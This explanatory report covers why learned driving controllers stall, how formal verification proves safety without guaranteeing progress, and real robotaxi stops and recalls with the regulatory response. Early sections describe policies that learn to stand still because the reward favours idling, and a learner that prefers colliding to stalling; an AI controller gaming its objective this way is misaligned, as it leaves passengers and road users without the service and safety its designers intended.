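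The results also leave some doubt about why CIM works. If it stalls less because it ignores misleading variables, restoring all 128 variables should make it stall more. Instead, the inertia rate was slightly lower, though a difference of two or three trips in 100 could easily be chance. Both versions have a separate speed predictor that uses the surrounding traffic but not the car's own speed as input, and that may be enough to reduce stalling. Selecting two variables had a clearer benefit when the researchers adapted both versions to a third town with only 100 examples. The collision rate was 9 per cent with two variables and 16 per cent with all of them, but the inertia rates were again close, at 20 and 22 per cent.

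The inertia rate does not show why a car stopped either. It includes any long halt, whether the policy copied a correlation from its training data, misjudged the traffic or learned to stand still because the reward favoured it. Like any measure of time at standstill, it also excludes cars that creep forward.

### Telling a bad reward from a bad habit

The remedy depends on the cause. A penalty for standing still has no effect on a policy that learns without a reward. If a policy stalls because driving scores worse than idling, more recordings of cars setting off will not help.

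A quick way to test why a policy stalls is to restart the car in the same place and traffic, but already rolling at 5 m/s. A policy that has only learned "if stopped, stay stopped" should keep driving, while one that stands still because it expects to crash further on should brake. The test requires no retraining, but it can mislead. If the reward consists mainly of a penalty for accelerating and braking, the policy will also stay stopped when stopped and keep rolling when rolling, so engineers could mistake a faulty reward for a bad habit.

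A more decisive experiment changes either the reward or the experience and keeps the other fixed. An imitation learner has no reward, so only its experience can be changed. An engineer could remove most of the waiting from the recordings, so that the car sets off in half of the remaining examples where it is stopped, and then retrain the controller. If the stall disappears, the correlation between being stopped and staying stopped caused it.

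Retraining a reinforcement learner with a new reward does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the car also behaves differently during training and collects different experience. Irfan and colleagues avoided this problem for their tabular policy by recording every training update and replaying the recording from the same starting table. In one replay they left out the updates in which something bad happened, such as a collision or a wheel going over the edge of the road. In another they kept those updates but deleted the penalties. Comparing the two replays makes it possible to tell apart what the car learned from the event itself and what it learned from the penalty.

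In one situation near a junction, the trained controller scored braking and steering left 6.14 points higher than driving straight on. This difference came from a single earlier attempt in which driving straight had taken the car off the road. When the researchers left that attempt out, driving straight scored 1.49 points higher. When they kept the attempt but deleted its penalty, braking still scored higher, but only by 0.48 points. The penalty accounted for 5.66 points of the total 7.63-point shift, and the rest came from the attempt's other reward and from its ending the episode.

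Across the whole loop, the car reached the goal from 33 of 40 positions with its training intact and from none in either replay. In the replay without penalties, it left the road every time. Deleting the penalties made this car reckless, so we can learn little about stalling from it, but the same method would work on a car that had learned to stand still. If that car sets off once the crash penalties are deleted from the recording, the penalties in the reward were keeping it still. If it still doesn't move, the recording may contain too few successful drives for the car to have learned the value of driving, and changing the penalties would not fix that.

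A replay cannot show what the car would have tried under a different reward, and it is exact only when the learned values are stored in a table. Most driving policies are neural networks, so engineers would have to retrain them on the stored data or estimate the effect of each experience.

Slow driving can also be a sensible response to poor sensors. Grabowsky and colleagues sometimes deleted nearby vehicles from the image that their car received, and a policy trained this way drove defensively. When the policy's input also identified the kind of error currently affecting the image, the car generally finished the route faster while still taking the risk into account. The first car was slow because it lacked information about when it was safe to go faster, not because of its reward or a misleading correlation. A penalty for standing still would have pushed it to drive faster without improving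 its view.

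## What formal verification of a learned controller establishes

Formal verification uses a mathematical model of a machine and its surroundings to prove that a property holds in every situation in a defined set, usually an infinite one. Simulation tests a controller only in the situations that arise during the runs. For learned controllers, the property to prove is usually a safety property, such as never hitting the car ahead, so a controller can pass verification and still stall or fall behind.

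### Following a whole set of states at once

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and calculates every state the machine could get to from there. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, apply it to cruise control. In their model, a state consists of the gap $p$ to the car ahead and the relative speed $v$, which is negative while the gap is closing. The leader's speed is constant. Every 0.1 seconds the controller picks a relative acceleration $a$ between −100 and 100 m/s², where positive values mean braking, and holds it until the next decision:

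$$p' = p + 0.1\,v + 0.005\,a, \qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a.$$

It is hard to work out everything an ordinary neural network might do over a range of inputs. The researchers therefore trained a special type of controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and has one fixed action for each. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Take a box of states that lies within one cell, such as gaps of 20 to 21 m and closing speeds of 30 to 31 m/s. Suppose the action there is to brake at 50 m/s².
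2. Calculate a box that contains every possible state 0.1 seconds later. Here the gap is between 17.15 and 18.25 m, and the closing speed is between 25 and 26 m/s.
3. Calculate another box for all the moments in between, because a collision could happen between two decisions.
4. If either box overlaps the unsafe set, which here means a gap below zero, the proof fails.
5. Otherwise, cut the new box along the borders of the cells and repeat the procedure for each piece.

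If all the boxes at one step lie inside the boxes from the previous step, no new states can appear. The analysis has reached a fixed point, and the controller is safe forever.

The boxes are slightly too large. In the example, only a car that began with a closing speed of 31 m/s can reach a gap of 17.15 m, and its closing speed is then 26 m/s, but the box also contains that gap with a closing speed of 25 m/s. A successful proof is still conclusive within the model, but a proof can fail because of states that cannot occur. Kresse and colleagues had a navigation controller that broke no rule in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification at the third step. The cause may have been a rare fault or the oversized boxes.

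### Repairing a cruise controller

When a proof fails, changing the last action before the collision is often not enough. A car closing on another at 30 m/s needs 4.5 m to match its speed, even when braking at 100 m/s², so it can't avoid a collision if the gap is smaller. The repair method, ReachECO, looks for another action in the cell where the proof failed. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on.

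Each search produces requirements for the actions in certain cells. A solver then looks for one action per cell that meets all the requirements, preferably close to the original controller's action. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the change affects. The loop ends with either a verified controller or the answer "unknown".

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers, which collided in 12 to 33 per cent of test runs. They started the analysis from boxes of states in which the gap was closing and below a chosen limit. The boxes covered about 96 per cent of such states from which braking could still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and every analysis reached a fixed point, so in the model no repaired controller can ever collide when started from a state in the boxes.

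The time this took depended mostly on what the program knew about the states in which a collision is already unavoidable.

| What the program knew about lost states | Gaps up to 30 m | Gaps up to 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it did not learn | 163 s | – |
| Nothing at first, but it learned during the run | 29 s | – |
| The same, with full braking as the only repair | 5 s | 19 s |
| Part of the set, calculated beforehand | 11 s | – |
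| The exact set | 3 s | 2 s |

With the exact set and gaps up to 100 m, the repair changed the action in about 8 per cent of states. Two methods retrained the controller until it passed. One took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97 per cent of states, and the other took about half an hour and changed it in 48 per cent.

### What the repair did to the task

The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repair. The controller earns up to 10 points per step for gentle driving and loses 2,000 for a collision. If the gap exceeds 200 m, it loses 800 and the episode ends.

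Fewer collisions explain nearly all of the increase. One controller crashed in 25.6 per cent of runs before the repair and averaged 3,943 points after it. If its crashes came almost at once, and its other runs already earned 3,943 points, its average before the repair should have been

$$0.744 \cdot 3943 - 0.256 \cdot 2000 \approx 2422.$$

The measured average was 2,440. For each of the other four controllers, the same calculation comes within 21 points of the measured average, so the repair seems to have barely lowered scores in the runs that were already safe.

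However, this reward is a poor measure of how well a car follows. A car that matches its leader's speed earns 10 points per step whether the gap is 10 m or 150 m, and the published comparison covers reward and collisions but not gaps. Hardly any of the repaired cars probably fell more than 200 m behind, because doing so lowers the reward by at least 800 points and the standard deviation of each controller's reward was only about 40.

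The verified property sets no upper limit on the gap. A car that always brakes at full force will never hit its leader from any of the starting states, so it is safe over any number of steps even as it falls further behind. But its gap keeps taking new values, so it would never reach a fixed point. A fixed point made of finitely many bounded boxes therefore implies a maximum gap, which an engineer could compare with the 200 m limit.

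### A proof that always allows braking

Theorem proving works with symbols instead of numerical ranges, so one proof can cover every reaction time and braking power. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about machines that move continuously while their controllers make decisions at distinct moments. The paper's model is a loop in which the other car picks any acceleration within its limits, the controller picks one at least every $T$ seconds, and both cars move.

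The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every pass through the loop and rules out a collision. For a car behind another, the invariant is that the two would still be at least a car's length $L$ apart if both braked to a stop now. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the follower brakes only at its guaranteed minimum $b$ and the leader at its maximum $B$:

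$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} + L \;<\; x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B}.$$

Here $x_e$ and $v_e$ are the follower's position and speed, and $x_o$ and $v_o$ are the leader's. The controller may choose an action only if the invariant will still hold at the next decision. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with $L = 5$ m, $b = 4$ m/s², $B = 8$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s. The minimum distance between their positions is then:

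| Follower's action | Allowed above |
|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² or harder | 30 m |
| Hold its speed | 50 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 61.5 m |

The invariant also requires a 30 m gap at these speeds, so braking is allowed in every state that the proof covers. If the controller proposes a forbidden action, a fallback action replaces it. Prebet and colleagues write that the fallback "simply tries to increase the distance with the other car", which means braking when the controlled car is the follower.

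The theorem guarantees that the cars always stay at least $L$ apart if the invariant holds at the start. It does not guarantee that the follower keeps up, arrives or moves at all. A neural network that always braked would pass verification, and the car would stop and stay there. The proof does not require the follower to fall behind, since it permits acceleration at 70 m, but it permits falling behind in every situation and closing the gap only in some.

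A companion theorem covers a car with another behind it. The fallback in that case is to accelerate, and stopping in front of a fast car can violate the safety condition. Each theorem involves only two cars, so neither covers a car with others both ahead and behind, where one fallback would be to brake and the other to accelerate.

Verification found faults that testing had missed. The researchers trained a network in a highway simulator where other cars often braked hard. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of states in which it chose an unsafe action. Simulations that started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

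### A safe protocol in which nobody changes lane

Liveness needs a separate proof. For example, the designers of one lane-change controller wrote it by hand and argued on paper that it was safe. Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, later checked it with UPPAAL, a tool that explores every possible run of a model with clocks.

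Under this protocol, a car first claims space in the next lane, much like switching on its indicator. If the claim overlaps with another car's claim or reserved space, the car withdraws its claim. Otherwise it reserves the space and moves over. The model had four lanes and three cars, all at the same constant speed. Cars A and B were almost level, with one empty lane between them, and car E had free space beside it.

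UPPAAL confirmed in under four seconds that no two cars ever reserve the same space. It also confirmed that the system never deadlocks, meaning that some further step is always possible. But in some runs, no car ever changed lane. Cars A and B both claimed the middle lane, detected the conflict, withdrew and claimed it again, endlessly. This is a livelock, in which the system stays active but makes no progress.

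In one of these runs, A and B made infinitely many claims without any time passing, so E never got a turn. Real cars cannot do that, so this was more a flaw in the model than a risk on the road. Schwammberger made each claim last for a set time, then used UPPAAL to prove that at least one car changes lane in every run.

Cars A and B could still block each other forever, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. This could happen on a real road. Schwammberger added a wait that could last anywhere from 1 to 4 time units, and UPPAAL verified that the cars no longer block each other permanently. One car may still succeed far more often than the other.

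Such proofs take much longer as cars are added. One liveness check took less than 2.7 seconds with three cars and 1,025 seconds with four, and it did not finish within a day with five.

### All safe strategies first, then the best one

Another way to get a useful controller is to prove safety for a whole family of strategies and then search that family for a good one, as the tool UPPAAL Stratego does. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) uses the tool for cruise control with the same top speed, accelerations and distance limits as the simulated platoon of Bloem and colleagues, but its cars can also reverse at up to 10 m/s.

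The tool first models driving as a game against the car ahead, which may do the worst thing possible at any moment. For every state, it calculates all the actions that still allow the follower to keep a gap of at least 5 m forever. The tool then models the car ahead as behaving randomly and uses reinforcement learning to choose the safe actions that minimise the total distance between the cars over a run.

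Ashok and colleagues also wrote a short rule by hand that describes the resulting strategy. It accelerates if that is safe, otherwise holds its speed if that is safe, and otherwise brakes. To decide what is safe, the rule imagines that the car ahead brakes and then reverses at full speed, while the follower takes the action for one second and then does the same. When both cars are driving at 10 m/s, this gives:

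| Gap | Safe actions | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Accelerate, hold, brake | Accelerate |
| 40 m | Hold, brake | Hold |
| 20 m | Brake | Brake |

Braking is safe in every row, so the first step allows a strategy that always brakes, and only the second step rules it out. Under this strategy, the follower would stop and then back away from the leader.

The assumption about reversing also makes the car follow at a greater distance. By this rule, the follower needs a gap of more than 47 m to accelerate and more than 25 m to hold its speed. If neither car could reverse, the same calculation would give 27 m and 15 m.

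The researchers then measured how much equally safe strategies can differ. The original strategy was a list of almost six million entries. To make it small enough for a car's computer, they turned it into a decision tree and simplified the set of safe actions, leaving the learner fewer choices. For example, where both holding speed and braking were safe, the simplified version might allow only braking.

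Without this simplification, the total distance was 2,627. One round of it raised the total to 3,618 and two rounds to 4,240. Some stronger versions had totals above 14,000, more than five times the original, although each had the same proof of safety.

The second step improves the average distance but does not prove any limit on it. The method also works outside driving. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021) used it in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* to control the outlet of a pond that collects rainwater from a town. The pond must never overflow, but it should also hold water long enough for dirt to settle. Keeping the valve wide open helps prevent overflow but gives the dirt less time to settle. *CommonUppRoad* (2024) describes the same two steps for driving, using reinforcement learning to reach a goal within a time limit.

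### Reaching the goal without failing on the way

A reach-avoid problem requires the machine to reach a target set of states without first entering a failure set. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) adapted reinforcement learning to this problem.

Showing separately that a machine can reach its target and that it can stay safe does not show that it can do both. For example, a drone can stay safe on its charger, and it could reach its customer if storms were ignored, but the only route leads through a storm that would destroy it. Even a reach-avoid requirement, which combines the two conditions, does not ensure safety after the target is reached. A car about to go over a cliff may still meet the requirement by crossing a finish line just before the edge, so the target should contain only states from which the machine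 can remain safe.

Ordinary rewards add up over time, so a gain at one moment can make up for a failure at another. Hsu and colleagues replace the sum with a score that depends on the worst moment before arrival:

$$\min_{\tau}\; \max\Big\{\, l(s_\tau),\; \max_{k \le \tau} g(s_k) \Big\}.$$

Here $l$ is negative inside the target and positive outside it, while $g$ is positive inside the failure set and negative outside it. Lower scores are better, and a negative score means that the machine arrived without failing. Measure both functions in metres, and take three runs of a robot:

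- It passes an obstacle with 0.5 m to spare and stops 0.3 m inside the target. Its score is −0.3.
- It stands still 2 m from the target. Its score is 2.
- It cuts 0.1 m into the obstacle and then reaches the target. Its score is 0.1.

Standing still now correctly counts as a failure. But if no safe route exists, a learner that minimises this score will collide rather than stall, because a collision scores 0.1 and a stall scores 2. The designer therefore needs a separate rule, such as stopping, for states from which the robot cannot arrive safely.

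Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor so that learning converges. The discounted solution includes only some of the states from which success is possible, but it misses fewer as the factor approaches 1. A neural network only approximates this solution, so they keep the guarantee by having a supervisor check the network's plans against a model.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to systems with random events. It sets a required probability of arriving safely and uses a calculated lower bound on that probability to search for the lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement.

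Reachability analysis can also prove that a machine reaches its goal. Under ReachECO's certificate for tasks with a goal, a machine can pass without arriving if it stays safe for the period checked. But in a spacecraft docking task, Kresse and colleagues followed the boxes for more than 850 one-second steps, until all of them had reached the dock. This proves that, in the model, every spacecraft that starts in the chosen region docks.

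Reach-avoid requirements are better suited to reaching a destination than to following a leader. A follower that has to get within 50 m of its leader meets the requirement the first time it does so, even if it then falls behind for good.

### When the model or the property is wrong

A proof applies to the model, and the real machine may differ from it. The braking power in ReachECO's cruise-control model is around ten times that of an ordinary car. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the modelled car needs 4.5 m to avoid a collision, while a car that can brake at only 8 m/s² needs about 56 m. A controller verified for the model could therefore brake far too late on a road.

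Even a simulator may not match the model used in the proof. Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" command in their highway simulator, with its original settings, lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s. They changed the settings so that the command did brake the car, but some cars still crashed while braking in situations that the proof had shown to be safe. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculated movement in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

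Some checks cover only part of the system. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated which actions a network might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then counted the share of tested states in which all those actions stayed within a safety margin. This check does not cover the robot's movement along its route. A standard learner with no safety constraint had the second-highest share of the seven methods, at 98.4 per cent, but it reached its goal in only 77 per cent of runs. It collided in 15 per cent and neither arrived nor collided in the other 8 per cent.

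A proof also cannot show that the engineer specified the right property. In ReachECO's cruise-control task, the reward penalised gaps above 200 m, but the unsafe set did not include them. Adding them would be simple, and the follower in that model can accelerate hard enough to keep up with a leader moving at constant speed. But behind a faster leader, like the sports car ahead of the loaded truck, no controller could guarantee a gap of at most 200 m, and the engineer would have to decide how far the follower may fall behind.

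## Robotaxis that stop on public roads

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, have stopped in traffic often enough since 2023 for cities, regulators and the companies that run them to document it. These cases are weaker evidence about learned controllers than the simulations are, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a reward, a safety check, a programmed rule or a broken component stopped a car. A robotaxi's software mixes learned parts with rules that engineers wrote, and operators do not publish their training objectives. The cases do show how a stopped car affects the people around it, which the simulations hardly measured.

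### Stopping as a fallback

Engineers often program driverless cars to stop and request remote help when the software cannot find a way to continue, according to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, cited in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. At Waymo, the Google subsidiary that leads the industry, a remote worker sends the car a signal about the safest action rather than steering it, and the car then usually drives on, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

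A minimal risk condition is the state a car should reach when it cannot continue driving. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts automated driving into levels. A level 4 car has to reach that condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says the standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

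### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go.

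Waymo (2026) describes how this went wrong in a filing to the state regulator. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal, and the remote team took longer to answer. A car waits until someone deals with its request, so some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

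A small overload of the remote team is enough to cause long waits, even if the cars' behaviour at each intersection has not changed. Suppose the team can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next car to request help will wait twelve minutes.

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible rule for a single car on an ordinary day, because the answer comes quickly and a mistake at an intersection could injure someone. But the rule Waymo describes has no deadline. For example, after a minute without an answer, a car could look for a place to pull over, which would at least clear the lane.

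Fortune described some cars that waited before intersections and others that stopped in the middle, where other drivers had to swerve around them. The backlog explains why cars waited before an intersection better than it explains why they stopped in the middle of one.

Before Waymo published its account, experts told Axios that they suspected a loss of cellular service. Smith also considered that possibility, as well as whether the cars had rejected the advice they received or Waymo had managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account fits a problem with the queue, though Waymo did not explain there how it ranked the requests. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, answering one car's request may not help until another car moves.

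Waymo's staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so they can react sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. The company says this lets the cars navigate "more decisively". It introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

The second change removes some human checks, but it also gives the car information it lacked before. Whether it reduces safety depends on how often a remote worker would have told the car to wait, and Waymo doesn't give that figure in either of its accounts.

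### What the city recorded

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transit agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. City staff identified 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one such vehicle was 41 minutes late. The fire department recorded three incidents of its own:

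- At about 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other units.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- After 5:32 pm, a Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to another fire. Eleven minutes later, a dispatcher called the company to have the car removed, and at 5:53 pm was still on hold.

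The car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before Waymo says the backlog began, so the backlog probably does not explain that stop.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least 63 retrievals in its report on a city hearing, which fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also gives the number of stalled robotaxis as more than 1,500, but that is the number of stops, which averaged almost two per car.

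Waymo's count includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The company did not publish a figure for a normal Saturday, so outsiders cannot tell how many stops the blackout caused. Even if every stop in the count had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for every long stop.

The city's count is probably too low because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Dispatchers received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. City records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

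Dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cancelling trips does not clear the road, because the cars already on it still have to leave.

At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and attributed it to the surge in requests. Its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators the company has per car, and checking the explanation would require both numbers.

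### Culver City, the Fourth of July and Wuhan

Other stops had different or unexplained causes. In early March 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck while turning right at one intersection in Culver City, near Los Angeles. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reports that this went on for several days and that Waymo had not replied to questions. An overloaded remote team would cause stalls in many places, so repeated stalls at one turn suggest a local cause. Either a deadlock between the planned route and a safety check or an error in the map would look like this to a bystander.

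On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront and then tried to go home. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which relies on New York Times reporting, says that Waymo cars blocked intersections and delayed some people by over three hours. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars apparently ran out of battery in the gridlock and stopped in the middle of the road. Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and move them.

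These cars stopped because their batteries were empty, and no policy could have kept them moving at that point. But a car standing in traffic with its systems running uses energy, and if it stands there long enough, it can no longer move out of the way.

The clearest case of a technical fault was in Wuhan, China, where more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without giving details, and Baidu did not immediately comment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The cars may have stopped because they could not drive, or because their software responded to a fault by stopping. Neither explanation is evidence of a learned preference for standing still.

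Wuhan also shows that a stopped car can be dangerous for its passengers, although a limit on the gap ahead would still have counted these cars as safe. Some passengers were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to get out. One passenger read an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

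### Police and firefighters as drivers

SFMTA describes how San Francisco's firefighters move a robotaxi that is blocking an emergency scene. They first try hand signals. If the car does not respond, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away.

The Austin Chronicle reports one such attempt in Texas. Police and firefighters signalled to Waymo cars for several minutes, through several traffic-light cycles, but the cars moved only after someone contacted the remote team. City officials said that the initial blockage had not affected patient care. Austin's public dashboard has logged 248 incidents with driverless cars since 2023, but that total includes collisions, near misses and other complaints as well as stalled vehicles.

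In March 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch counted at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to drive a Waymo car. These included a mass shooting in Austin and a wildfire in California, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), a summary written by a language model. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* quotes a recording TechCrunch obtained of a Waymo worker speaking to an emergency dispatcher. The highway patrol had turned all traffic around, but the worker said the company's car was "not able to turn around" and wanted officers to drive it away.

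Waymo has its own roadside team for robotaxis that stop on the road. At the San Francisco hearing, its representatives agreed with city officials that removing disabled cars depends too much on first responders.

Six removals is a minimum, since it covers only the cases that reporters found. Whether a stop becomes public also depends on who sees it. *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*, an article in the "trending" section of the car magazine Motor1, describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection before she called the police. A stall on an empty street at 3 am may never become public. San Francisco officials wrote in 2023 that the stops they knew of were probably a fraction of the total because most happened late at night.

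### How regulators count stopped cars

In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, noted that companies did not have to report in detail when their driverless cars were "not moving when they should be". It then created the category of stoppage events, one of the state's two official definitions of a stopped driverless car. A stoppage event is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo's 1,593 stops are stoppage events. The company objects that without expert review, nobody can be sure the remote help was necessary in every case.

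The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, added its own category, "vehicle immobilization", in new rules on 28 April 2026. It covers a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Advice from a remote worker does not count as driving. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for legislators, says the DMV had previously known of such incidents only from social media and the news.

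| What the car does | Stoppage event? | Vehicle immobilization? |
|---|---|---|
| Waits 90 seconds in a lane for advice, then drives on | No | No |
| Waits 40 minutes in a lane for advice, then drives on | Yes | No |
| Stands in a lane for ten minutes until staff drive it away | Yes | Yes |
| Creeps along at walking pace and holds up traffic | No | No |

Under the DMV's definition, the blackout would have produced at most about 63 immobilizations, and possibly fewer, because Waymo also retrieved cars parked out of the flow of traffic. The other stops would not appear in the DMV's figures, however long they lasted. The new reports do include details that the public did not have after the blackout, such as how long each car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

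The commission's stoppage data could fill this gap, but Waymo treats its stoppage data as confidential and disclosed the blackout figures only as an exception. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such confidentiality claims. For Zoox, another robotaxi company, an independent index of regulatory filings called Platform Aeronaut lists 935 rows in the file of driverless stoppages for April to June 2026 and 50,433 rows in the file of driverless trips. If each row is one stoppage or one trip, Zoox had almost two stoppages per 100 trips.

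California also collects data on hard braking. A company must report when a car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. The report must include the type of object that triggered the braking, which could help identify needless braking. However, the rule applies only to cars with a testing permit, not to those with a permit for commercial deployment.

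In 2023, federal regulators investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, over complaints of inappropriate hard braking that had led to rear-end collisions. They closed the case in 2024 after Cruise corrected its software.

Under other new rules, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds since 1 July 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that officials can declare an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. A car that cannot move will stay in the zone despite the instruction, and neither deadline covers the time it takes to remove it.

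If a company does not comply, the DMV can now limit the size of the company's fleet, the area it covers or the conditions in which it drives. Previously, the department's only formal option was to suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

### Fewer serious crashes

Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles (204 million km), according to BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer*. Entrepreneur gives a later figure of 94 per cent. Federal data on all driverless car companies since 2021 include 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These are totals, so they do not show how driverless cars compare with human drivers over the same distance.

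These statistics leave out delays to ambulances and passengers stranded on ring roads. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo's cars reduce the risks that come with human drivers but create new problems for emergency services. According to Futurism, San Francisco's transit control centre has spent an average of about 20 minutes on the phone with Waymo to resolve such problems. A full comparison with human drivers would include these delays, but no one has published an estimate of the harm they cause.

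It is also unclear whether the cars' readiness to stop contributes to their low crash rate. Waymo attributes its record to avoiding crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error, and a car could avoid many of those without waiting for confirmation at a dark traffic light.

### Cars that should have stopped

The same fleet also fails in the opposite way, by driving into closed areas. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, it issued another recall because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists 4,488 affected cars and eleven incidents since 1 October, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Three of the incidents happened days after a software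 update meant to prevent them, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block its path. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California then banned the company from the state's freeways, and that Waymo stopped using freeways in other states too.

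Flooding has led Waymo's robotaxis both to drive into danger and to stop where they block traffic. In May, Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. On 18 November, its cars in San Francisco stopped at flooded streets and blocked intersections until the company paused its service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

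| Situation | Car stopped or stayed put | Car drove on |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded street | Blocked intersections in San Francisco | Drove into floodwater in San Antonio |
| Officers directing traffic | Ignored hand signals to move in Austin | Moved off after an officer had stopped it, and crashed |
| Closed road | Could not turn around when police turned traffic back | Entered closed freeway lanes |

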